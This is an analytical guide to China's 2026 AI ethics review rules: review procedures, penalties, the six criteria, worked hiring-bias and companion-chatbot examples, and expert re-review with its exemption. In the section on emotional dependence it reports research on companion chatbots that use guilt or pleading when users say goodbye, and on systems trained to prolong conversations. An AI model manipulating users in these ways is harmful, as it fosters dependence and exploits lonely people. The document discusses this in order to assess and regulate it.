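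The Measures also set no end date for follow-up. They require it for approved research and development, so it should end when the project does, but that date is hard to determine for a product that its developers keep improving for years.

### Registration and records

Only projects on the re-review list need individual registration. The organisation must register each one on the national platform within 30 days of approval, with its plan and the results of both reviews, and update the entry when something changes. By 31 March each year, it must also report on how these projects went. Service centres must register and report too.

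The authorities have no complete list of AI projects that have passed an ethics review. They learn about most projects only through the committees' annual reports, and neither set of Measures specifies how much detail a report must contain. If a company wrongly decided that its project was not on the re-review list, the project would never appear on the platform, so the authorities could not discover the mistake there.

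The 2023 Measures require each committee to have a system for managing its files, so that others can trace how it reached a decision, but do not specify how long to keep the files or what they must contain. A useful file would contain every version of the application, the names of the members present, the votes, the reasons and any declared conflicts of interest. Committees must publish their review system and procedures, but do not have to publish their decisions.

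### Who supervises the reviewers

The Ministry of Science and Technology guides the supervision of research ethics in all fields and built the registration platform. MIIT leads this supervision for AI, together with other departments, and coordinates emergency reviews. Each ministry supervises AI ethics reviews in its own sector, and each province does so in its own area. The science ministry must share the registration data on AI with the other ministries.

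A hospital that develops a diagnostic tool could answer to both the health authorities and its province, with MIIT responsible for AI policy in general. If the health ministry has special rules for such reviews, they take priority under Article 35 as long as they fit the spirit of the Measures. This division makes sense because MIIT has few experts in medicine, but each authority may assume that another one is checking.

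The Measures give cities no role of their own. Article 33 defines "local" authorities as the provincial departments that the provincial government has put in charge. A pilot city could help companies and collect information, but any formal powers over ethics review would have to come from the province.

Anyone may report a suspected violation. Organisations and authorities must keep a channel open for reports, but the Measures do not guarantee protection or anonymity for employees who use it.

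The organisation first investigates violations by its staff. If the organisation or its head is under suspicion, the authority above it takes over. If there is no such authority, as with many private companies, the province's science and technology department organises the investigation. For a government-funded project, the body that manages the funding investigates.

### Penalties

Because the 2026 Measures cannot create penalties, the sanctions come from the four laws named in Article 32. None of these laws sets a fine specifically for skipping an ethics review, so the sanction depends on what else the organisation did wrong.

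The Personal Information Protection Law has the heaviest fines. If a company trains a face recognition system on photographs it had no right to use, the authorities can order it to stop, confiscate its illegal gains and suspend the service. In serious cases, Article 66 allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. The managers responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan and barred from senior posts for a time.

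**The Data Security Law** covers all data, including data that doesn't identify anyone. A company that neglects its duty to protect data may receive a warning and a fine. If it refuses to correct the problem, or a large leak results, Article 45 allows fines of up to 2 million yuan and the closure of the business.

**The Cybersecurity Law** applies to the security of networks and the products that run on them. It could apply if a company left its model open to attack and an intruder took control of it. The authorities can order corrections, issue warnings and impose fines.

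**The Law on Progress of Science and Technology** is the only one of the four that directly targets breaches of research ethics. Its sanctions affect publicly funded organisations most, so if a company that funds its own research skips the review but handles its data properly and harms nobody, the likely result is an order to correct the mistake.

The penalties are therefore weakest where ethics review adds the most protection. Regulators can already punish a company that misuses personal data, whether or not it had an ethics review. But when a company's chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it without breaking any data rule, the review may be the main safeguard, and the penalties for skipping it are light.

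Reviewers can also face sanctions. Under the 2023 Measures, committees and their members commit a violation if they help an applicant forge papers, show favouritism, abuse their power or neglect their duties. Those Measures do not mention service centres, which barely existed at the time. Article 32 of the 2026 Measures does cover the centres, because it applies to anyone who breaks the rules while doing work related to AI ethics.

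### One project from submission to follow-up

Suppose a logistics company in Wuhan wants to develop software that assigns shifts to its 800 warehouse workers. The company has a seven-member ethics committee, and the project is not on the re-review list. For the calendar, we assume that the count of working days excludes the day the decision arrives, and that a revised application gets a new 30-day period.

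| Date | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 July 2026 | The project leader submits the application | None for the committee's reply |
| Wednesday 8 July | The committee asks for the test methods and the source of funding, both missing | It must name all missing papers at once |
| Monday 13 July | The leader sends the missing papers | None |
| Wednesday 15 July | The committee accepts the application and chooses the general procedure | Decision due by 14 August |
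| Thursday 30 July | Six members meet. Four vote for revision, because workers cannot challenge a shift that the software gives them | Four of six votes is just enough |
| Friday 31 July | The leader receives the decision | Appeal due by Wednesday 5 August |
| Thursday 20 August | Instead of appealing, the leader submits a new plan that lets workers ask a human manager to change a shift | None |
| Monday 24 August | The committee accepts the new plan | Decision due by 23 September |
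| Thursday 10 September | The committee approves the project by five votes to one, and work can start | Follow-up due by 10 September 2027 |
| Monday 16 November | The leader reports that the company wants to add data on walking speed from workers' wristbands | Prompt report required |
| Friday 20 November | The committee says that this would need a new review, and the company drops the idea | None |
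| By 31 March 2027 | The company submits the committee's annual report for 2026 | 31 March |
| By 10 September 2027 | The committee holds the first follow-up review and checks whether managers really do change shifts when workers ask | Generally 12 months after approval |

The approval in this example took 66 days, although the committee met every deadline. Missing papers and revisions like these are common, so a company that plans for one month because of the 30-day limit will often be late.

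A successful appeal would have been faster. If the leader had appealed on 5 August with good grounds, the committee would have had to make a new decision by 14 August. But for the appeal to succeed, the same members would have had to change their minds about a plan that still gave workers no way to object.

If the project had been on the re-review list, the vote on 10 September would have completed only the first stage. The expert panel would have had up to 30 days from receiving the company's request to re-review the project, and the committee would then have made the final decision. The company would have had another 30 days to register the project, and the first follow-up would have been due within about six months of the final approval.

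## Judging a project's ethical risks

The committee in the Wuhan example sent the shift software back because workers could not challenge the software's decisions. The 2026 Measures have no rule on that exact point. Article 15 lists six areas for reviewers to examine, and the reviewers decide what standard a project must meet in each.

The six areas are questions without units, weights or pass marks, so Geopolitechs's term "operationalized indicator system" makes them sound more exact than they are. In the Chinese text that 清风物语 reprints, reviewers "focus on" them (重点关注), so a committee may raise other concerns. No rule requires a project to fail if it does badly in one area. MIIT's explanation lists incomplete standards and a lack of tools among companies' difficulties, and Article 6 encourages work on auditing tools, open datasets for ethics review and tests for particular uses.

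Most of the list predates the Measures. The 2021 norms already included well-being, fairness, privacy, controllability and responsibility. Their sixth requirement was better ethical literacy, whereas the 2026 list has transparency.

### The six criteria

**Human well-being** comes first. Reviewers check whether the project has scientific and social value, whether its aims help people and sustainable development, and whether the benefits justify the risks. For a tool that reads chest X-rays, good evidence would be a trial that compares how many tumours doctors miss with and without it. A sales forecast would prove little, since people often buy products that don't benefit them.

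The text does not specify whose benefit counts. A scheduling tool can save a company money while leaving its workers with less sleep. Zhang Daqing, a historian of medicine at Peking University whom 张 quotes, points out that the risks of medical AI overlap with existing inequality. Older people, for example, often benefit less and find the risks harder to recognise. Averages can hide these differences, so reviewers should ask for the expected benefits and harms for each group.

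**Fairness** covers how the team selects its training data and whether the design of the algorithm, model and system is reasonable. Reviewers also look for measures against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨), which means using software to squeeze more work out of people. A delivery app does this if it shortens the deadline whenever riders meet it. A delivery app's developer could show that riders can meet the deadline without speeding or skipping breaks. For most other systems, the basic evidence is a comparison of the people in the training data with the people the system will affect, plus the error rate for each group.

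Article 15 does not list the groups to compare. A committee could use the list in the 2023 rules for generative AI services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), issued by the CAC and six other bodies, which covers ethnicity, belief, country, region, sex, age, occupation and health. The word "reasonable" is harder to define because people disagree about what fair treatment is, as the hiring example below shows.

**Controllability and trustworthiness** require a system to be robust, so that it keeps working in open environments, in extreme situations and under interference. Users must be able to control, guide and intervene in its basic operation, and the team needs plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies. The developer of a delivery robot could show how it behaves in snow, in a crowd and when a child covers its camera, and time how long an operator takes to stop it. Reviewers may learn more from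 a failed test that led to a repair than from a report that the robot passed every test.

The criterion does not set a level of robustness or define "user" (使用者). For dispatch software, the user could be the manager who runs it or the rider who follows its instructions. Geopolitechs writes that ride-hailing and food-delivery systems must now include a human override to prevent the exploitation of workers. Article 15 does not mention these platforms. If only the manager counts as the user, the software can pass even if the riders have no say.

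**Transparency and explainability** have separate tests. The developer should "reasonably" disclose what the system is for, how it works, how people interact with it and what could go wrong, and should use effective technical means to make the system easier to explain. The team can check the disclosure by giving a draft notice to a few intended users and asking what they understood. Reviewers can check an explanation by changing the facts and running the model again. For example, if a loan model gives low income as the reason for a refusal, they can raise the income in the file. If the result stays the same at any income, the explanation is at best incomplete.

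The text does not specify who should receive the disclosure, so a company might tell the reviewers everything and its users very little. It also sets no minimum for explainability. Technology limits what a committee can demand, and Wei Yiming, the expert in Yao's article, lists explainable AI among the technologies that companies and universities still need to develop. A committee that insisted on a full explanation of every output would have to reject most chatbots. It makes more sense to demand better explanations where a decision can lose someone a job or a loan.

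**Traceable responsibility** requires the team to keep logs or similar records with enough information about the data, algorithms, models and systems to trace every stage. A simple check is to pick one output from the test phase and ask which model version produced it, which data went into that version and who approved it. The logs are not good enough if the team needs a week to answer.

The Measures do not specify how long to keep the logs or how detailed they must be. More detail is not always better, because a full record of conversations with a companion chatbot contains users' secrets. Logs also show what happened but not who is liable. If a hospital uses one company's model, trained on another company's data, all three may dispute liability for a wrong diagnosis even with a perfect log, so reviewers can ask to see their contracts.

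**Privacy protection** applies to the collection, storage, processing and use of data, and to research on new data technologies. A good application would list each kind of personal data, where it came from, why the team needs it, who can see it and when the team will delete it. The developer of a language model can also test whether users can get the model to repeat personal details from its training data.

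Article 15 requires "sufficient measures" without describing them, but reviewers can turn to the Personal Information Protection Law, which is much more detailed. The law protects "personal information" (个人信息), a broader category than the article's "private data" (隐私数据) because it includes ordinary details such as a name linked to a workplace. The law applies regardless of the article's wording, so a team should use the broader category.

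### The general tests

MIIT's explanation adds some general tests, which reflect the common standards in the 2023 Measures. Reviewers check that the staff are qualified, the project has scientific and social value, its risks are reasonable given its benefits, and its risk controls and emergency plans are sound and workable. Article 15 already covers most of these tests, with staff qualifications under responsibility, and the project's value and its balance of risks and benefits under well-being.

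The test for risk controls is a useful addition because a project can have an emergency plan that would never work, such as "Staff will monitor the system and respond to problems". A workable plan specifies who monitors the system, what they look for, when they must act and how they switch it off, even outside working hours. Reviewers can ask the team to run a drill.

Neither the Measures nor the explanation lists the qualifications that staff need. These qualifications should depend on the people at risk as well as on the technology. For a chatbot that talks to people with depression, a team of three excellent programmers is qualified only if someone with clinical training works with them.

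The Measures also contain no formula for weighing risk against benefit, and simple arithmetic can mislead. Suppose a system for processing welfare claims saves 10,000 people five minutes each, or more than 800 hours in total, but wrongly stops payments to three families. The hours saved do not show whether the harm to those families is acceptable. A reviewer should ask how likely and how serious each harm is, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the people who bear it also benefit. The project looks much better if the agency can restore the payments within a day than if an appeal takes six months.

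### The two reference guides

The Notice gives the pilot cities two existing guides as reference standards for their assessments. According to SESEC's summary, one covers AI ethics risk assessment and the other covers the ethics of generative AI. The summary does not give their full titles or issuers, or describe their risk categories or any method for grading risks.

Several published documents address similar topics, but none is a clear match. In January 2021, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines on preventing ethical security risks in AI. They cover research, design, deployment and use, according to SESEC, but their title refers to prevention, not assessment. TC260 also drafted guidelines on ethical security in AI applications. These were open for comment until 26 April 2026, less than two weeks before the Notice, according to Lexis China's *TC260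 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026).

A federation of e-commerce companies in Guangxi published a standard on content safety and ethics review for generative AI, *生成式 AI 内容安全与伦理审查规范* (2025). Its subject is relevant, but a ministry would be unlikely to choose a regional trade body's standard for a national pilot.

Two other documents came too late for the pilot, which ended on 30 November 2026. Xinhua's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026) reports that on 24 November China announced it had worked with other countries on a proposed international standard for handling generative AI risks such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models. 南方网's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026) reports that a guide to the ethics of developing intelligent robots was out by 1 December.

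If the guides contain a grading scale, a company needs to know it before writing its risk assessment. A company in a pilot city should ask its service centre which editions the reviewers use. The guides are only reference standards, so a poor grade would not automatically decide the outcome. Under the 2026 Measures, reviewers consider the likelihood and severity of risks when they choose a procedure, but the Measures contain no scale for either.

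### Five types of risk

CCID, a research institute under MIIT, has published a more detailed classification. Its policy and law institute sorted the risks into five types in *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025). The policy and law institute says it advised on the ministry's AI ethics rules, so the study gives some idea of how people close to the drafting think about risk. The last column of the table matches the study's five types to the criteria in Article 15.

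| CCID's risk type | What it includes | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Infringement | Violations of personal data rights, harm to life and health, breaches of intellectual property | Privacy for data; controllability for physical harm; none for intellectual property |
| Discrimination | Discriminatory decisions and generated content | Fairness |
| Social harm | Content that spreads bad values or false information; misuse that causes financial loss or mental distress | Well-being, but only loosely |
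| Unclear responsibility | Difficulty in deciding who is responsible; unfair division of benefits and responsibility; confusion over whether AI is a "subject" | Traceable responsibility |
| Loss of control | Weaker human abilities and independence; people no longer able to control AI | Controllability |

Transparency has no row of its own because CCID treats secrecy and "black box" algorithms as causes of several risks. An opaque system may not hurt anyone, but if it discriminates, its opacity makes the discrimination harder to find and prove.

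Of CCID's five types, social harm fits the criteria least well. It includes deliberate misuse, which applicants no longer have to assess, so working through the five types would remind a committee to ask about misuse.

The 2021 TC260 guidelines use a similar scheme. SESEC's account of them mentions risks to social values, individual rights, fairness and clear responsibility, which correspond to four of CCID's types. It is unclear whether the pilot's two reference guides use the same types.

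CCID describes the risks and their causes but does not grade them, so its table can help reviewers find a risk but not decide whether it is acceptable. CCID consulted more than ten companies, including Huawei and Tencent, and they asked for regulation that distinguishes better between uses and levels of risk.

### A hiring model

Suppose a company is developing a model that screens applications for technician jobs. In a test on old applications, the model selects 300 of 1,000 men and 90 of 500 women for interviews. All figures in this example are invented.

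- Pass rate for men: 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30 per cent
- Pass rate for women: 90 ÷ 500 = 18 per cent
- Difference: 30 − 18 = 12 percentage points
- Ratio: 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60

Women pass 60 per cent as often as men. At the men's rate, 150 women would have reached an interview, 60 more than the model selected.

Article 15 does not set a lowest acceptable ratio, and SESEC's summary does not show whether either reference guide does. China's numerical tests for AI measure other things. For example, the national safety standard for generative AI services, which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology*, uses pass rates for samples of content. A committee could not use a chatbot's pass rate on such a test to decide how large a gap between men and women is acceptable in hiring.

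In 1978, American regulators adopted a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.80 is evidence of a possible problem. The rule has no legal force in China, but a committee could use it to decide when to look more closely. The ratio for the model in the example is well below 0.80.

A reviewer should first ask whether the gap could be due to chance. With 1,500 applicants, that is very unlikely, because a model that treated both groups alike would produce such a gap less than once in a million tests. With only 50 men and 50 women, the same rates would mean 15 men and 9 women. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the company would need a larger test.

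Next, the reviewer needs to know how many applicants were suitable for the job. The company could ask experienced technicians to judge the applications without seeing the applicants' names or sex, or the model's decisions. The table shows two possible results for the women.

| | Men | Women, case 1 | Women, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Passed by the model | 300 (30%) | 90 (18%) | 90 (18%) |
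| Suitable, according to the technicians | 400 | 200 | 120 |
| Suitable and passed | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 81 of 120 (67.5%) |
| Unsuitable but passed | 30 of 600 (5%) | 10 of 300 (3.3%) | 9 of 380 (2.4%) |

In case 1, men and women are equally likely to be suitable, but the model misses most of the suitable women, which is strong evidence of bias. In case 2, suitable women pass as often as suitable men, and the gap in pass rates comes mainly from the technicians' judgement that fewer women were suitable. The ratio is 0.60 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

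Case 2 can still be unfair. The technicians may share the prejudices of the people who made past hiring decisions, or the job advert may require something the work does not, such as ten years without a career break. The reviewer should ask how each requirement relates to the job, and which parts of an application influence the model most. Removing the applicant's sex from the data is not enough if the model can infer it from a women's college or a period of maternity leave.

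The reviewer should also find out what happens to the people the model rejects. Under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, people can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them, and can refuse to accept one made by a machine alone. These rights may be hard to use if nobody at the company looks at rejected applications.

The committee could then reach any of the three main decisions:

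- **Approve the project**, if the facts are as in case 2, the requirements really do match the job and a person checks rejections. It would be wise to ask for the same figures at the follow-up review.
- **Ask for revision and review it again**, if the facts are as in case 1 and the company can probably fix the cause. For example, the model may be marking people down for gaps in employment. The company would remove that factor and repeat the test on applications the model has not seen.
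- **Refuse the project**, if the company cannot find the cause, or if it knows the cause and wants to keep it.

A pass mark of 0.80 would have made this quicker but not necessarily better, because a company could reach it by passing more women at random while the model still missed most of the suitable ones.

### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence is one of the two risks Xinhua gave as reasons for the pilot, but Article 15 does not mention it. It fits best under well-being. The closest match in CCID's scheme is the weakening of human independence, which it classes under loss of control. The 2023 rules on generative AI services are more direct about children. Article 10 requires providers to take effective measures to prevent minors from relying excessively on their services or becoming addicted to them.

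Dependence on a chatbot is harder to measure than a gap in hiring. The time people spend with a chatbot is easy to count, but it isn't a reliable sign of dependence. A student who practises English for three hours a day may be fine, while someone who talks to a companion chatbot for 20 minutes may have stopped calling friends. Reviewers need several kinds of evidence and need to rule out harmless explanations.

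| What to measure | Possible warning sign | Harmless explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time of use | Use grows and users sleep less | Users study or work at night |
| Contact with other people | Users see friends and family less than before | They have moved or been ill |
| A break of several days | Users feel distress, or try to cut down and fail | They miss a practical tool |
| The chatbot's reply to a goodbye | It pleads or makes the user feel guilty | The user asked for a role-play |

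*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) used several of these measures in a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, who answered questionnaires on loneliness, contact with others, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent and to socialise less. But participants chose how long to use it, so the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. A developer could borrow the questionnaires but would also need a comparison group that does not use the product.

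The goodbye test is cheaper and can be run before the public uses the system. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. A committee could have testers say goodbye a few hundred times, and also tell the chatbot that they want to delete the app or that they no longer need their friends. The committee should also ask what the developers trained the system to achieve. If they rewarded it for longer conversations, reviewers have reason to worry even if the first test results look good.

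The CAC took a similar approach in draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. The draft barred providers from designing services to create dependence or replace social contact. It also required them to assess how dependent users were, step in when they found addiction, and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The two-hour reminder is simple to apply, but it would miss someone who returns for 15 minutes every hour of the day. Assessing dependence could identify that person, but it means monitoring very private conversations, so the privacy criterion applies too.

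Even a good trial can leave the committee with a difficult choice. In another invented example, 150 retired people use a companion chatbot for eight weeks while 150 others wait their turn. On average, the users become less lonely, but 12 of them stop seeing a friend they used to meet every week, compared with 3 in the waiting group. The average result looks like a success, while the fourfold difference looks alarming. The reviewers would need to know who the 12 people are, whether they are content with the change and whether their friendships recover when the trial ends.

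Asking for revision would be a reasonable decision. The developer could have the chatbot encourage users to keep up their friendships, make it easy to leave, and arrange for a trained person to contact users who seem to be withdrawing. It could then run the trial again for longer than eight weeks, since dependence may take months to develop.

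## Expert re-review of high-risk projects

The re-review list, an annex to the 2026 Measures, names three kinds of AI project that must go before an outside panel as well as an ethics committee or service centre.

### The three classes

All three entries come from the 2023 Measures, whose list of seven covers all fields of research. In CSET's translation, the other four concern biological and medical work, such as creating new species or treating mental illness with brain implants.

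**Human-machine fusion systems** (人机融合系统) are on the list if they strongly affect people's "subjective behaviour", emotions, or life and health. A clear example is a headset that reads a patient's brain signals and stimulates the brain to relieve depression. It works as one system with the patient's body, and it is meant to change the patient's mood. The Chinese text joins the effects with "and", but CSET's translation and *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) both use "or". That makes more sense, because a device that changed people's moods without harming their health would otherwise be left off the list.

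**Models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and steer social consciousness** form the second class. A clear case is the algorithm that picks the news for an app with 20 million readers. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王, 洪 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, suggest large-scale virtual presenters and AI opinion leaders as examples. A program that writes meeting minutes would not qualify. CSET's translation again has "or" where the Chinese has "and". The difference could matter here because the Chinese, read literally, covers only systems that can do both.

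**Highly autonomous decision systems** are on the list if they are meant for settings with risks to safety or personal health. Software that drives a lorry with nobody on board clearly qualifies, but software that warns a human driver about a pedestrian does not, because the driver still decides. The Measures don't define "highly autonomous", so it is harder to place a system that shuts down a reactor unless an operator objects within ten seconds.

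The list leaves out much of what people worry about in AI. Xinhua linked the pilot to two risks, including algorithmic discrimination, yet a hiring model fits none of the three classes. Losing a job offer to a biased model is a serious harm, but it isn't usually considered a harm to safety or health. The committee or centre therefore judges most such projects without an outside panel.

Under Article 5 of the 2023 Measures, the committee also decides whether a project is on the list. MIIT and the science ministry can change the list together with other departments, so a committee should recheck it before each decision.

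### From the first review to the final decision

The expert panel reviews only projects that have passed the committee's first review, so it can overturn an approval but not a refusal.

The organisation applies for the re-review, or the lead organisation does if several share a project. The Measures do not explain how an independent developer, who has no organisation, would get a re-review.

Under Article 22, the receiving authority depends on who the applicant is:

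- **Central state-owned enterprises**, and universities, institutes and hospitals directly under central Party or state bodies, apply to the relevant ministry. Peking University, for example, would apply to the Ministry of Education.
- **All other organisations** apply to the provincial department in charge of AI ethics. A private company in Shenzhen would apply to Guangdong province, not to the city.

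The 2023 Measures mentioned both kinds of authority but did not specify which applicants each should handle. The new rule is clearer, but a central enterprise may still be unsure which ministry is relevant. For example, a state-owned carmaker that develops driverless lorries might consider either MIIT or the transport ministry relevant.

For the application documents, Article 23 refers to the 2023 Measures, which require everything on their own document list, as the Chinese text on the Shanghai government's website shows. A company that prepared only the AI documents must therefore add the missing items, such as declarations of conflicts of interest. It must also submit the first reviewers' opinion and anything else the authority requests.

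The panel has at least five members, including leading specialists in the technology and experts in fields such as ethics and law. In the Chinese text, the minimum of five applies to the whole panel, though CSET's English translation could be read as requiring five technical specialists plus the others. Members of the committee that did the first review cannot take part, and the experts must declare any direct interest in the case. The authority may have a service centre run the re-review, but not the centre that did the first review.

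The experts have two main questions to answer about the first reviewers' opinion:

- **Does it comply with the rules?** The opinion has to follow Chinese law, national provisions and ethics requirements.
- **Is it reasonable?** The opinion has to assess the possible risks and the planned safeguards fully and appropriately.

Both questions concern the committee's opinion, so the panel does not have to repeat the whole review. But the experts need to study the project themselves to tell whether the committee missed a risk, and they can call in the committee and the developers to explain the project. Under the 2023 Measures, a reasonable opinion must also take account of the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science. This could help a company argue that the country needs its technology badly enough to accept some risk.

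The panel can only agree or disagree. Either opinion needs the support of two-thirds of all the experts, so a panel of five needs four votes even if one member is absent. If the panel splits three to two, it has no valid opinion, and the Measures do not provide for this. A committee in the same position can send the project back for revision, but the panel cannot. The authority would probably ask the company informally for changes and let the experts vote again.

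The authority must reply within 30 days of receiving the application, including the time it takes to find the experts. The 2023 Measures say "generally" within 30 days. The 2026 Measures drop this word and do not provide for an extension, so the limit is stricter on paper. But no article treats silence as approval, so a company that has received no reply after 30 days still cannot start work.

Finally, the committee or centre decides "on the basis of" (根据) the panel's opinion. The phrase leaves some doubt about whether the opinion is binding, but the panel in effect has a veto, because Article 47 of the 2023 Measures makes it a violation to carry out a listed project that has not passed re-review. A rejected applicant can appeal only to the committee, which cannot change the panel's opinion.

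### The exemption in Article 26

A project can skip the panel if it meets two conditions:

- The state already regulates the activity through registration, filing, licensing or a similar measure, in areas such as synthetic media, recommendation algorithms and generative AI services.
- Compliance with ethics requirements is part of that regulation, as a "condition for approval" or "regulatory content" (审批条件、监管内容).

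The Chinese text separates the last two terms with only a list comma, which translators interpret differently. CSET's translation of the draft, which had nearly the same wording, uses "and", while Geopolitechs uses "or". If both terms must apply, few filings would qualify, because a filing is not normally an approval. The article names filing as one of the measures that count, so "or" is the better reading.

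The exemption removes only the panel. The project still needs its first review and stays on the re-review list, so the follow-up every six months and the duty to register should still apply.

The 2023 Measures have a similar exemption, but it names only administrative approval "and other regulatory measures". The AI text adds registration and filing, which are usually much easier to obtain than approval. It also drops a sentence requiring regulators and the organisation to strictly fulfil their own responsibilities for ethics, though that duty arguably still applies under the 2023 Measures.

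Article 26 does not specify who decides whether a project qualifies. A company could decide for itself and find out years later that the authorities disagree, so it would be wise to get the provincial department's view in writing.

### How a CAC filing can replace the panel

The exemption matters most for the second class, because the CAC already regulates services that influence public opinion. Take the news app with 20 million readers, whose owner wants to develop a new recommendation model:

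1. The model can push a story to millions of people and shape what they think about it, so it belongs to the second class.
2. The app can sway public opinion, so it must file its algorithm under the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms. It must also carry out a safety assessment, as 解, 任 and 周 explain. The first condition of Article 26 is satisfied.
3. Article 7 of the same rules requires the provider to have a system for ethics review. Ethics is therefore part of the regulation, and the second condition is satisfied too, at least if "or" is the right reading.
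4. The company's committee reviews the project, and no panel checks the result.

The same steps work for synthetic media. Both the companies that supply the technology and those that offer the service must file, and the rules again require a system for ethics review. The rules on generative AI also require a safety assessment and a filing from services that can influence public opinion. These rules are vaguer about ethics, because Article 4 only requires providers to respect social morality and ethics.

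The CAC's test is also easier to meet than the definition of the second class. A service must file if it has either public opinion attributes or the capacity to mobilise people, whereas a project falls in the second class only if it can both mobilise opinion and steer social consciousness. Almost any product in that class that reaches the Chinese public will therefore need a filing. A generous reading of Article 26 could exempt most of the class from re-review, making it harder for the pilot to meet its minimum number of re-reviews.

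The third class is less exposed, since a driverless lorry does not need the CAC filing required of systems that can influence opinion. However, the areas in Article 26 are only examples. The maker of an automatic insulin pump could argue that its medical device licence counts, because any clinical trial for the licence needs an ethics committee's approval.

### Relief from double work, or a gap?

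Article 26's heading in the draft, "Coordination with Other Regulatory Measures", supports MIIT's view that the exemption spares companies unnecessary work. The two systems do overlap. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms prohibit unreasonable price differences between customers and require a switch that turns off personalised recommendations and a special mode for minors. An ethics committee would ask about much the same things under fairness and controllability. If the CAC has already dealt with them, a panel could delay a company by a month and find nothing new.

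The argument against the exemption is that the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms let a provider file up to ten working days after the service starts, whereas the expert panel has to agree before development begins.

| | Expert panel | CAC algorithm filing |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before development starts | Up to ten working days after launch |
| Main papers | The first reviewers' opinion and the full application | Details of the service and the provider's own assessment of its algorithm |
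| Who looks at them | At least five outside experts | Officials of the CAC or its provincial office |
| Formal test | Whether the first review was lawful and reasonable | Whether the papers are complete |
| Outcome | Agreement or disagreement | Filing, or no filing if papers are missing |

Events during the life of a service can also trigger safety assessments. Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)* lists triggers including a marked rise in users, the spread of illegal or harmful information, and a written notice from the authorities, none of which can occur while a model is only a research plan.

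For generative AI, the CAC looks at more than paperwork. The national safety standard covers both the training data and a model's answers to test questions. According to CSET's introduction to its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the final standard added detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of the training data unless the developer has permission. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely. Even if they can, the standard is mainly suited to finding bad content, such as insults to an ethnic group. It is unlikely to catch a chatbot that is always pleasant and slowly replaces a user's friends.

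MIIT's argument is therefore convincing for content and users' rights, but weak for decisions developers make early, such as what to reward a model for. By the time a company files, it has spent its money and will resist starting again. A filing also doesn't show whether the company's own committee did its job properly, which is the panel's central question.

The size of the gap depends on when a project counts as under the CAC's rules. If a project counts because its finished product will need a filing, the company can skip the panel at the start, and no outsider has to look at the project until launch. If the company must already have filed, the exemption mainly helps with new versions of existing services, because a new project cannot have a filing yet. That would close most of the gap, but companies would also lose most of the benefit of the exemption.

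The wording of Article 26 fits both readings. It refers to activities in areas where the state "implements" (实行) filing, which suggests that being in such an area is enough. It also says that re-review need "no longer" (不再) take place, which suggests that another check has already happened. 段 and colleagues illustrate the exemption with a company that has completed its safety assessment and filing. Requiring completion is the safer reading, and it makes more sense, since a check that has not happened yet cannot make another one unnecessary. MIIT's explanation repeats the article almost word for word, so it does not settle the point.

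Research that never becomes a public service is not exempt from expert re-review on either reading. Suppose a university builds a model to study how thousands of automated accounts could sway an online debate, and keeps it in the laboratory. The CAC's rules on generative AI apply only to technology that an organisation offers to the public, so they would not cover this model. The project would belong to the second class and go to the panel.

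### A companion chatbot

Suppose a private company in Chengdu wants to develop a chatbot for adults who live alone. It would run on a phone, remember earlier conversations and talk to users like a friend. The company expects 300,000 monthly users. The project needs a first review because it may affect users' health, but it is less clear whether it also needs re-review by an expert panel.

#### Is it a human-machine fusion system?

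The chatbot could well have a strong effect on emotions, but to require expert re-review it must also be a "fusion" system, a term that neither set of Measures defines.

On the narrow reading, fusion means a machine works as one with a person's body or brain, as the headset does. This fits the ordinary sense of the word. The entry also comes straight after the one on brain implants in the 2023 list, which suggests its drafters had similar devices in mind. A phone app that the user can close at any time would then be outside the class.

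The wide reading includes any system that becomes closely involved in a person's thoughts and feelings. It explains why the entry mentions behaviour and emotions, which would be odd if the entry covered only devices such as artificial limbs. Both readings give the entry a purpose beyond the 2023 list's separate entry on brain implants, which covers only clinical studies of invasive devices.

段 and colleagues think human-like AI is very likely to be on the list. They place companion robots in the first class because these robots affect people's emotions. A robot is no more "fused" with its owner than an app is, so their reasoning should also apply to the Chengdu chatbot. They even argue that users often project more emotion onto a chatbot than onto a robot, because a chatbot has no body and users imagine what is missing.

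The narrow reading fits the word better, but the wide one fits the purpose of the list and the worry about emotional dependence. Until MIIT clarifies the term, the company should assume that its chatbot is on the list, because skipping a necessary re-review would be a violation, while an unnecessary one would take some weeks.

#### Does the exemption apply?

The CAC's final rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, halfway through the pilot. They cover services for the public in mainland China that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) includes AI companions and virtual relationships among these services, so the rules clearly cover the Chengdu chatbot.

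Five bodies, including the CAC and MIIT, issued the rules as a numbered order, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*. This makes them ministerial rules, which rank above the 2026 Measures and can set their own fines.

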